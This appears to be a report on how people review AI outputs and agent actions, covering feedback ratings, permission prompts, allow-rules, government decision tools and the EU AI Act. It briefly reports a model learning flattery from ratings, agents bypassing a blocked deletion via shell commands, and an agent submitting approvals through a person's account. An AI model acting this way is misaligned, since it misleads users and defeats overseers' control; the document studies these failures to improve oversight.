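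A thumbs-up for a correct answer looks the same as one for a flattering answer. Suppose users who leave ratings approve of 60% of honest answers and 70% of flattering ones. A reward model trained on those ratings will score flattery higher, and collecting a million more ratings will only make its estimate of the difference more precise. The ratings also don't show how much was at stake. An unfunny joke and encouragement to stop taking medication can each get one thumbs-down, and some users may well give the encouragement a thumbs-up.

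A text box would not necessarily have stopped users from rewarding answers that agree with them, because someone who enjoys an answer for that reason will probably praise it as insightful. The problem is partly the user's judgment as well as the feedback format. Models can also learn to win approval for wrong answers, which makes that judgment even less reliable.

The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases, the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Neither statement estimates how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, so the case shows that using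 such a signal is a plausible danger, without showing how large the effect is.

OpenAI's tests had a related weakness. Before the release, a small number of users tried the update, and OpenAI judged the results partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If such ratings favour flattery in training, they will also favour it in a test. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the positive numbers. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let qualitative concerns block a release.

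### Asking users for more than a thumb

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked at eBay, studied how products could collect more useful feedback. They inspected 40 products and found that 32 had tools for collecting feedback on their AI features. They had 24 eBay employees evaluate some of these tools, then tested their own design with 13 eBay users.

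Participants easily recognised the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons but disagreed about what they were rating. Even when a screen showed a single AI-written item, some thought the thumbs referred to that item and others to the whole feature. Some participants with a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, skipped the thumbs and searched the menus for another way to report it. A developer who counts thumbs may therefore miss some of the worst cases. Products also asked for details about bad experiences far more often than about good ones, so a thumbs-up is especially hard to interpret.

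Most participants liked having both a short list of preset reasons and a text box. Several thought the presets would help the company sort feedback and the text would provide the specifics. Small details of the form changed what participants thought they could report.

| Design | How people understood it |
|---|---|
| Rounded buttons for the preset reasons | Most doubted or didn't realise that they could choose several |
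| "Do you have any other feedback?" above the text box | Some thought the box was only for problems missing from the list |
| A text box two or three lines high | A few thought the company wanted a short answer |
| "Harmful or unsafe" | Most thought of physical danger, not online harassment |

Someone who doesn't realise that two boxes can be ticked will report one fault, and the record will suggest that the other was absent.

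Frik and colleagues recommend a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating followed by optional presets and optional text, with a separate route for reporting serious problems. They cite a 2023 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which a combination of ratings, preset reasons and free text gave the best learning results. Frik and colleagues did not train a model on the answers they collected, so their study cannot show whether their design produces better training data. Their 13 users were also responding to imaginary problems while a researcher watched, and would probably write less at home.

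### What a richer answer costs

In *Peering Through Preferences*, a 2023 study, 26 crowdworkers on $18 an hour supplied 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons for $1,000 in total, or about 17 cents for each of these simple judgments. CH-Wang and colleagues timed reviewers on a much harder task. The reviewers took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers and 455 seconds to complete the whole form. At $18 an hour, that would cost about $2.10 and $2.28.

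The richer format added only 36 seconds, or 9%, to the time each comparison took, because reviewers had to read both answers carefully in either case. The same 36 seconds would more than double the time spent on a permission prompt, since Hossain and colleagues' reviewers typically decided in 33 seconds on the fullest screen.

More detailed feedback also varies more between reviewers. CH-Wang and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.47 for the choice between two answers and negligible for the exact passages marked and reasons given. Reviewers who mark different faults may still accept each other's criticisms, so low agreement does not mean that they contradicted one another. But a developer who relies on one reviewer's comments will get a very incomplete list of faults.

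Developers can raise agreement between reviewers by discarding judgments that differ. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.49 to 0.88 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments for each pair of answers and removed the pairs that remained disputed or tied. *RLBFF* kept a criterion only if every other reviewer of the same answer had raised something similar, which left about 100,000 of 1.2 million criteria. This filtering removes careless remarks, but it also removes a valid remark when only one reviewer spotted a subtle error. It can also silence minorities. Frik and colleagues cite a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries in which average scores concealed the preferences of minority groups.

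Finally, a comment's value depends on how accurately it is interpreted. Three volunteers compared 126 of the criteria that remained after filtering in *RLBFF* with the original comments. By majority vote, they judged 88.9% of the criteria faithful, though they agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.45). CH-Wang and colleagues used software to check that each rewrite changed one thing at a time, but they did not ask the reviewers whether the rewrites had fixed what they disliked.

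A review interface could let reviewers confirm how the system interpreted their comments. If a reviewer comments that an email tells the auditor too much, the system could show its interpretation, "Use less detail in all emails to auditors", with buttons for yes, no and "only this email". This would take another few seconds and would catch some misreadings before they became training data. None of these studies tested this step.

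## Usage records and interviews from coding agents

Companies that sell coding agents can see how very large numbers of people respond to review screens in ordinary work. These records contain no planted errors, so they show what people clicked but not whether those decisions were right.

Anthropic published usage figures for Claude Code in August 2026, alongside its tester experiment. Users approved 97% of permission prompts and rejected 3%, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval.

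### Why people reject more plans than prompts

Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts reflexively, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The figure for plans seems to support the claim about reflexive approval, because users appear to push back when something gets their attention. But Anthropic reports only overall rates and does not compare how the same person answers plans and prompts, so the difference may just be that people who ask for plans are more demanding.

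The plans may also have been wrong more often than the commands. An agent writes a plan early in a task, when it may have misunderstood the request, whereas many prompts concern small steps such as running a test. A reviewer who rejects 75% of bad items and 1% of good ones in either dialog would reject 39% of plans if 51% were bad, and 3% of commands if 2.7% were bad. Someone who paid equal attention to both could therefore produce Anthropic's figures.

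Plans also give people more to disagree with. Wang and colleagues consider plans and previews of file changes the most informative things agents present for approval, and raw one-line commands among the least informative. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they intervene in an agent's work. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), both of which a plan can reveal. Only 34% said they intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

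The plan dialog also invites comments. *Permission modes*, a page of Claude Code's documentation, lists three ways to approve a plan and a button labelled "Keep planning with feedback". Anthropic does not say whether it counts that button as a rejection. If it does, the 39% includes people who liked most of the plan and wanted one change. The approval buttons also set how closely the user will supervise the work that follows, so users have good reason to read a plan more carefully than a single command.

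Finally, overseers see plans less often than prompts. Anthropic writes that prompts can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, and its paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

Different data would test each explanation.

| Explanation | Useful data | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Plans are more often wrong | Experts judge a random sample of plans and commands without seeing the user's answer | Experts find many more bad plans than bad commands |
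| Plans carry more meaning | Some users, chosen at random, see what a command would do | These users reject more bad commands but few extra good ones |
| Plans invite comments | Separate counts of outright refusals and requests for changes | Few people refuse a plan outright |
| Plans come less often | Each user's answers, with the number of dialogs already seen that day | Users reject fewer bad plans and bad commands as the number rises |

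The experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports the second explanation, since people approved fewer forbidden requests when the screen gave more information. Public records might help test the third. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, sorts users' objections into corrections, rejections and reports that something is broken. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an early release of that collection with another source, totaling 20,574 sessions with users' messages and the agents' actions. Researchers could use these messages to distinguish a refusal from a request for changes. To compare the dialogs properly, they would also need to know what each one displayed and which button the user chose.

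### How users escape the prompts

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule, which lets certain shell commands run without prompting the user. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and that another 43% have rules for programs such as Python, which are nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so the share of active users with a very broad rule could be about 48% or about 24%.

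Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used bypass mode, which turns the prompts off. This figure counts users who made a small exception together with users who removed all review, so it doesn't show how many gave up on prompts entirely. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, is a clearer sign.

People may choose these options without meaning to grant lasting permission. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The ordinary button gave the agent unrestricted use of a tool. The study also tested a version that limits each grant to a specific boundary, and participants chose "Always Allow" more often with that version. In the auditor's case, a narrow grant might cover emails to this auditor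 with the summary totals attached, while a broad one would cover all email.

Allow-rules also distort the approval rate. Suppose an agent asks about 1,000 actions and the user rejects 30, for an approval rate of 97%. If a new rule removes 500 prompts that the user would have approved, the user rejects 30 of the remaining 500, and the approval rate falls to 94%. This looks like stricter review, although the user now sees only half of the actions.

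In March 2026, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93%. The later figure of 97% means that rejections fell from 7% to 3% of prompts. Growing use of allow-rules should have raised the rejection rate, so something else must have changed. Anthropic does not explain the fall, but the agent may have made fewer bad requests, users may have become less careful, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

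Some users who stop approving each action still watch the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

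Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions in advance to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but most of the common reasons for interrupting had little to do with safety. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A model inferred these reasons from the sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more help. And an interruption prevents harm only if it comes in time, which is difficult when a command can delete a folder in less than a second.

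### What developers say they do

Interviews and surveys can supply some of the reasons that logs don't record. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
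| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check which file they name | 31.8% |
| I approve them by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check writing, deleting or extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

These answers suggest that many people ration their attention. That is sensible if they can recognise a risky request at a glance, but a command with a familiar name can have a dangerous effect that is easy to miss. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have become careless than admit it. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another described skipping review when work was due in three hours.

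Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, which matters for agents that learn from past clicks. In the Boltzmann model, a tired reviewer has a low β, so their approvals are weak evidence of what they want. An agent that assumes a high β will infer from 50 hurried clicks that the user is happy for it to take the same action again.

Their interviews also show that a rejection can be ambiguous. One participant refused several requests while an agent was debugging a program. The agent then stopped asking and tried another approach, and the participant could not tell whether it respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish between "you may not read my passwords file" and "do not attempt anything that needs my password". A menu could offer these as two buttons.

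Wu and colleagues found that developers who review their agents' code carefully do not necessarily review their agents' actions carefully. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An action can do damage that never appears in the code, for example by sending a password to an outsider.

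Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in each file, were less likely to approve without scrutiny four types of risky action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. But the survey cannot establish that inspecting diffs caused the extra care, since cautious people may both read diffs and question commands.

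Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than others did.

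Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished the others suspiciously fast. People can also overstate their own diligence. Nearly half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they read requests carefully, yet Anthropic's paid testers caught only 14% of dangerous commands. The two groups differed, so this does not prove that the respondents misjudged themselves, but it is a reason to treat their answers with caution.

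### Harm in manual and automatic sessions

Anthropic also tried to compare how much harm occurred under manual approval and auto mode. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, limited to accounts whose holders had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action and scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

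Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained an action that scored at least 7 and that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity it tested. It does not report how many sessions it graded, so readers cannot calculate the uncertainty.

The larger problem is that users chose their mode. Anthropic had advised people to keep reviewing actions themselves on high-stakes infrastructure, where a mistake is most likely to score 7 or more. If users followed this advice, they did their most dangerous work in manual mode, which alone could have produced the gap. Access also differed. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic offered auto mode to Team plan customers, with two specific models, before extending it to others.

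The users may also have differed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while the type of work explained 2.1%. People who choose auto mode may therefore have other habits, such as keeping better backups or writing clearer instructions, that affect how much damage occurs.

Selecting flagged sessions adds another difficulty, because the monitoring may flag sessions in the two modes at different rates. For example, it might flag auto mode sessions in which the classifier blocked an attack and no harm resulted. The numbers below are invented, but they reproduce Anthropic's percentages.

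| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions with serious harm | 0.063% | 0.063% |

Here the two modes are equally safe, and only the number of harmless sessions that the monitoring flagged differs.

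The label "manual" may also be misleading, because an allow-rule can let a command run in manual mode without anyone seeing a prompt. Auto mode sets aside the broadest allow-rules and has the classifier check the commands they would have let through. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from missing prompts rather than careless answers.

Some of these biases may make auto mode look worse. For example, people may use it for longer tasks, which give an agent more chances to do harm in each session. The tester experiment also supports Anthropic's claim that the classifier catches more than typical users do. But the flagged sessions cannot show how much harm the same people would have avoided by doing the same work in the other mode.

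The change of default offers a better test. On August 14, new sessions on some plans began defaulting to auto mode, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Anthropic could compare the change in serious harm across all sessions in each group, whichever mode people used. That would largely remove the effect of people choosing their own mode, though something else might have changed for one group at the same time.

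### Reports of damaged files

Public complaints give a closer view of how review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 reports of agents misusing file access, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where developers report software faults. The reports include 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused known damage.

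User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approving each one, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. Six reports must involve both problems, because the two figures add up to 111.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed one uninformative prompt after a user asked it to replace one word in a file outside the project. It requested permission to run a long chain of shell commands that checked for the file, edited it and then searched it, and it offered an option not to ask again about that type of edit. Short commands can be just as hard to judge, because approving a routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code the script contains to run.

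The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports and the software around the model contributed to 218, so careless or poorly informed approval was rarely the only cause. In some cases, an agent that could not delete a file with one tool used a shell command instead. A clearer approval screen does not help if the agent can get the same result without triggering the screen.

The reports cannot be used to estimate how often review fails. Someone who reads a prompt and stops a deletion has little reason to write about it, so successful reviews are mostly missing. Products with more users will also tend to produce more complaints. The collection is better evidence of how things go wrong and how serious the harm can be. Among the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved data or secrets that the user could not fully recover.

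### What an approval record leaves out

A log can record the time, the request and which button the person pressed, but not whether they read the request, why they approved it, or whether they should have. Interviews can help explain why people approved requests, and errors planted on purpose can help show whether they should have.

Even the approver's identity can be uncertain. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined approvals at a small financial software company where Manji led the engineering team. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into the main version of its product, not counting routine updates by a bot. Each had passed a required test and had an approval from an account other than the author's. But 71 had only approvals that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account, and nobody had recorded whether Manji or the agent had made each decision,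 though both had made some.

Written reviews were not clear evidence that a person had read the changes, either. One engineer at the company had agents read the changes and draft the reviews, then checked the agents' findings before posting. Reviewing this way is real oversight, but the reviewer may miss whatever the agents missed.

The same engineer approved two changes "with one precondition", which was written as free-form feedback. GitHub acted only on the option chosen from the menu, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the precondition being met. Manji recommends putting conditions in a request for changes, which blocks the merge. The paper also recommends giving agents their own accounts and recording a person's decision through a channel that no agent can use.

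### Returning control and reviewing changes later

Newer designs let reviewers do more than approve or reject. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, has two kinds of human check. User confirmation is a simple approval. With return of control, the agent hands back the proposed action before running it, and a person can change the action's parameters or add context.

In the auditor's case, the parameters would include the recipient and the attachment, so the reviewer could replace report.csv with the file of totals and let the email go out. Like LangChain's edit option, this is a structured form that the agent has already filled in, which makes corrections easy and sets a strong default.

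OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, varies the form of oversight with the risk. It asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to keep watching on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Watching lets a person object to actions that no confirmation prompt covers, but it requires sustained attention, which interviewees said they lacked.

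Zhong and colleagues propose moving much of the review to the end. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The user can then see which files the agent changed and doesn't have to predict what a command will do. The agent can also inspect and undo its own work. In 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer interactions with the user than the usual setup and had the same success rate.

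People might miss a bad change in a long list at the end of a session. Delayed review also works only for actions that someone can undo. YoloFS still prompts the user before an agent reads sensitive files, because the agent can't unsee a secret. An email to the auditor would likewise need approval before it was sent.

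## Review forms in hospitals, courts and government offices

Officials and doctors were approving and overruling software long before coding agents existed. Lawsuits, information requests and clinical trials have revealed some of the forms they used and the decisions they made. Those decisions kept people in detention or delayed their medicine, so the stakes are easier to see than in a log of permission prompts. But an agency rarely changes a form without changing something else at the same time, which makes the form's effect hard to isolate.

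### A tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides whether many of the people it arrests must stay in detention while their cases proceed. In 2013 it began using a risk-assessment tool to advise its officers. Judge Alvin Hellerstein's opinion in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020) summarises the tool's history as the plaintiffs alleged it. At first the tool could recommend release without bond, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. ICE removed the tool's ability to recommend bond in 2015 and its ability to recommend release in mid-2017, which left detention as its only substantive recommendation.

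David Hausman, a political scientist, analysed the New York office's decisions for the plaintiffs. This table covers only people the tool had rated low for both flight risk and danger.

| Officers' decision | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detention without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |
| Total | 874 | 322 |

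The law still allowed officers to release people, but after mid-2017 the tool no longer included release among its possible recommendations. An officer who wanted to release a low-risk person could no longer get a recommendation that supported it.

The missing option may not explain the whole change, because the plaintiffs also alleged that the New York office had adopted a blanket policy of refusing release at about the same time. If managers wanted everyone detained, officers might have complied whatever the tool recommended. The earlier change supports this doubt, because removing the bond recommendation in 2015 doesn't seem to have caused releases to collapse by itself. Officers released nearly half of low-risk people in 2013 and 2014, according to the complaint, and 47% over the whole period up to June 2017, according to Hausman's figures. Yearly figures could show a different pattern.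 Comparing New York with ICE offices that had the same tool but no alleged policy would be a better test.

ICE denied that the policy existed. One of its New York managers declared that officers still considered each case, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with a conviction or pending criminal charges. That could explain an overall rise in detention, but it is a weaker explanation for the rise among people whom ICE's own tool rated low-risk.

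Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction in March 2020, which meant that the plaintiffs had shown a strong likelihood of winning but the case was still undecided. The New York Civil Liberties Union, which represented them, said the order required ICE to assess each person individually and restored release decisions within 48 hours of arrest.

The opinion also cites cases in which courts inferred from an agency's conduct that it had a policy, even though the agency denied it. In one, a regulator had applied a schedule of fines in more than 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only eight. A lopsided approval rate proves little by itself, as the earlier example of reviewers A and B showed. Hausman's evidence is stronger because it compares the same office's decisions about people with the same risk rating.

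Individual outcomes would have revealed much less. An immigration judge later refused bond to Jose Velesaca, one of the two named plaintiffs, because of his history of drink-driving. Detaining him may therefore have been defensible even if the officer who first detained him never considered an alternative.

### Reasons required only for disagreement

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend actions to immigration officials. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of information requests. Officials must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. They also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance.

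Both rules favour accepting the recommendation. The required explanation adds work only to rejecting it, like the typed corrections that made people flag fewer errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The time limits have their effect later, when an official who reconsiders may be too late to reverse an acceptance but can still reverse a rejection.

The Home Office gave a more modest description of IPIC in evidence set out in a decision by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator. It said the tool applies rules to records and recommends what the next immigration action "to be considered" could be, so that staff don't have to search for cases. An easy Accept button does limited harm if accepting a recommendation only opens a file for proper review, but it matters a great deal if accepting settles what happens to the migrant. Training materials mention recommendations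 on deportation and bail conditions, but the Home Office refused to tell Privacy International exactly which decisions the tool informs.

Computer Weekly reports that Privacy International filed a 94-page complaint in August 2025, arguing that "design nudges" led officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The group asks what would stop officials from rubber-stamping when they also face targets and backlogs. This worry is reasonable, but the documents the group describes don't include a measurement of how often officials catch errors.

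A good reason to collect explanations for rejections is that they can help programmers find rules that work badly. The Home Office could get the same information without making disagreement more work than agreement by asking officials for a reason in a random tenth of all cases, whichever way they decided. It would then also have some reasons for acceptances, which the current form never collects.

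Between 2014 and 2019, job centres in Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. If the algorithm put one person in ten in the wrong category, advisers corrected at most a tenth of its mistakes. So few changes would be appropriate only if the algorithm was right about nearly everyone, which seems unlikely for a system that relied on data such as age, education and work history.

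The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) writes that the screen made the algorithm's output hard to assess, but also that advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule the algorithm. Some local managers discouraged or even forbade changing the category because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Advisers in those offices would probably have left the category unchanged however the screen was designed.

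### Blocking the order

Drug alerts reverse the usual roles. When a clinician orders a drug, the software may show a warning, and the clinician decides whether to go ahead. Most alerts are easy to dismiss, so hospitals have tried making some much harder to get past.

Strom and colleagues (2010) tested such an alert in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The alert appeared when someone ordered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin cause dangerous bleeding. The researchers called it a "nearly hard stop" because it blocked the order in almost all circumstances. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

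| | Nearly hard stop | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Treatment delays that led to early termination | 4 patients | None |

The block changed what clinicians did far more than the ordinary arrangement did. But two patients waited too long for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, and the researchers ended the trial early. There were four delays and 111 withheld orders, or about one delay for every 28 withheld orders, though a rate based on so few delays is very uncertain.

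The trial's measure of success could not detect this harm because it counted every abandoned order as a good response, even when the patient needed both drugs at once. In the terms used for AI review, the block stopped more bad orders but also caused false rejections, and someone had to look at the patients to find them. Whether the tradeoff was worthwhile depends on how many bleeds the alert prevented, which the 57% figure does not measure.

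Strom's group tested a milder obstacle in a companion trial. Before continuing, clinicians had to answer a customised alert about taking warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians gave the desired response to 25% of these alerts, compared with 28% of ordinary alerts that required no answer. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that requiring an answer helped. The two trials used different drugs, so they can't show exactly how much of the hard stop's effect came from blocking.

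A block with no exceptions may be sensible for a dangerous action by an AI agent if delay does little harm. Sending a file to an auditor, for example, can wait an hour. But a hospital that blocks urgent drugs needs a fast way to reach someone authorized to release them, including at night.

### What clinicians write when they override an alert

Hospitals often require a reason before a clinician can override an alert. Grizzle and colleagues (2007) examined 291,890 overrides of drug-interaction alerts at US Veterans Affairs medical centres, where prescribers typed their reasons. For the most serious alerts, prescribers had to give a reason, yet 53% of the entries gave none. Prescribers could evidently get past the compulsory text box by typing a few meaningless characters. The researchers judged only 20% of the reasons useful to someone checking the order.

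Preset reasons solve the problem of empty answers but not of empty meaning. In a study of drug-allergy alerts at a Boston hospital, Hsieh and colleagues (2004) found that physicians overrode 80% of them. In a sample of these overrides, the reasons were:

| Preset reason | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| Aware/will monitor | 55% |
| Patient does not have this allergy or tolerates the drug | 33% |
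| Patient already takes the drug | 10% |

"Aware/will monitor" fits almost any alert. A pharmacist can't learn from it why the drug was worth the risk or what the physician planned to watch for. The second reason is far more useful because it points to a possible error in the patient's record. A hospital could use it to correct the allergy list and prevent the same false alert next time.

A decision to override an alert can be sound even when the recorded reason is uninformative. About 6% of the patients in Hsieh and colleagues' sample had an adverse reaction to the drug, but the researchers considered none of these reactions preventable because the overrides had been clinically justified. Many of the alerts weren't worth following, and a physician who knows this will reasonably pick whichever reason is quickest to enter.

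The two studies cover different hospitals and different alerts, so comparing them can't show whether forms work better than free text. They do suggest that it is more useful for a designer to ask who will use the answer than which format to choose. If choosing "will monitor" opened an order for the relevant blood test, the physician would be committing to a specific next step. That choice would also take more effort than the other reasons, so some physicians would probably choose one of those instead.

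### Planted errors for exam proctors

There is no catch rate for any of the government cases above, because nobody knew which recommendations were wrong. Duolingo avoided this problem with its online English test, in which software flags signs of possible cheating and human proctors accept or reject each signal. Duolingo reports that it tested proctors with false signals, and that they rejected 50% of them before it changed their guidelines and 71% afterward.

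Those are catch rates in this report's terms, because a false signal is a mistake by the software. The improvement came after a change of instructions, so a poor catch rate is not necessarily caused by the buttons.

The new guidelines might have made proctors readier to reject any signal, without making them better at telling cheats from honest candidates. Suppose proctors had previously rejected 10% of genuine signals. If their ability to tell the two apart stayed the same and only their threshold moved, by enough to raise rejections of false signals from 50% to 71%, they would now reject about 23% of genuine signals. A test of the guidelines therefore needs genuine cases as well as false ones.

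It also needs enough false signals. With 100 before the change and 100 after, a rise of 21 points would have a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 34 points. With 20 before and 20 after, the interval would include zero.

Airport security applies the same idea more continuously. Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model, inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners immediately whether they caught or missed them. This measures attention and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. It also makes threats seem more common than they are, which should make screeners more suspicious. That may suit an airport, but in a benefits office it would produce extra false rejections.

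### What Article 14 requires

Few laws have specific rules about review screens. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including through suitable interface tools. The system must enable a reviewer to do the following, in proportion to the circumstances:

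| What the reviewer must be able to do | What a screen would plausibly need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Known weaknesses and signs of unusual behaviour |
| Remain aware of automation bias | At least a warning, and perhaps a design that encourages checking |
| Interpret the output correctly | Evidence and explanations the reviewer can follow |
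| Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | A way to refuse, and a way to undo an earlier acceptance |
| Interrupt the system safely | A stop button or similar control |

The first three abilities depend mainly on the channel to the reviewer and the last two on the channel from the reviewer. Article 14 does not choose between menus, forms and free text. A screen with Approve, Reject and Stop might well comply if the evidence were good enough and the reviewer could reverse a mistake. IPIC's shorter window for changing an acceptance shows how a system could offer that last power and still ration it. (IPIC is a British system, so the Act is only a point of comparison.)

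Article 14 sets a stricter rule for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". These rules were due to apply in August 2026. Amendments that year gave most global companies until December 2027 to comply, according to McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*.

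### Why awareness of bias may not be enough

Article 14 refers to automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. They worry that providers will treat the duty as a notice requirement and merely tell reviewers that automation bias exists. Wu and colleagues' survey of developers suggested that knowing about a danger does not necessarily make people careful.

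Laux and Ruschemeier's second objection is that Article 14 gives the duty to enable awareness of automation bias to the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. The bias also depends on tiredness, workload, training and whether reviewers answer for the results, which the deployer mostly controls. They argue that both should be responsible for the causes they control, and that Article 14's demand for effective oversight should mean measures that actually reduce the bias. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases.

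A provider anxious to comply could have the system express doubt about every output, so that reviewers reject more of them, including some that are correct. The deployer would pay for the needless corrections, and some of the people affected would lose the benefit of a correct decision.

Enforcement would be difficult even with a clearer duty. One bad approval can't show that a reviewer was biased, because unbiased people also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could examine how an organisation arranged its reviews, including the time stamps on decisions. Time stamps would show if someone approved a long file in two seconds, but they would be less useful for identifying ordinary errors. Review times did not reveal such errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

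Sometimes there is no agreed right answer against which to judge a reviewer's decision. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow from Langer and colleagues, a recruitment system counts as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer who accepted the list might have ignored a warning, or might have sensibly refused to read much into a difference of one person. EU discrimination law doesn't set a fixed percentage that would settle the matter.

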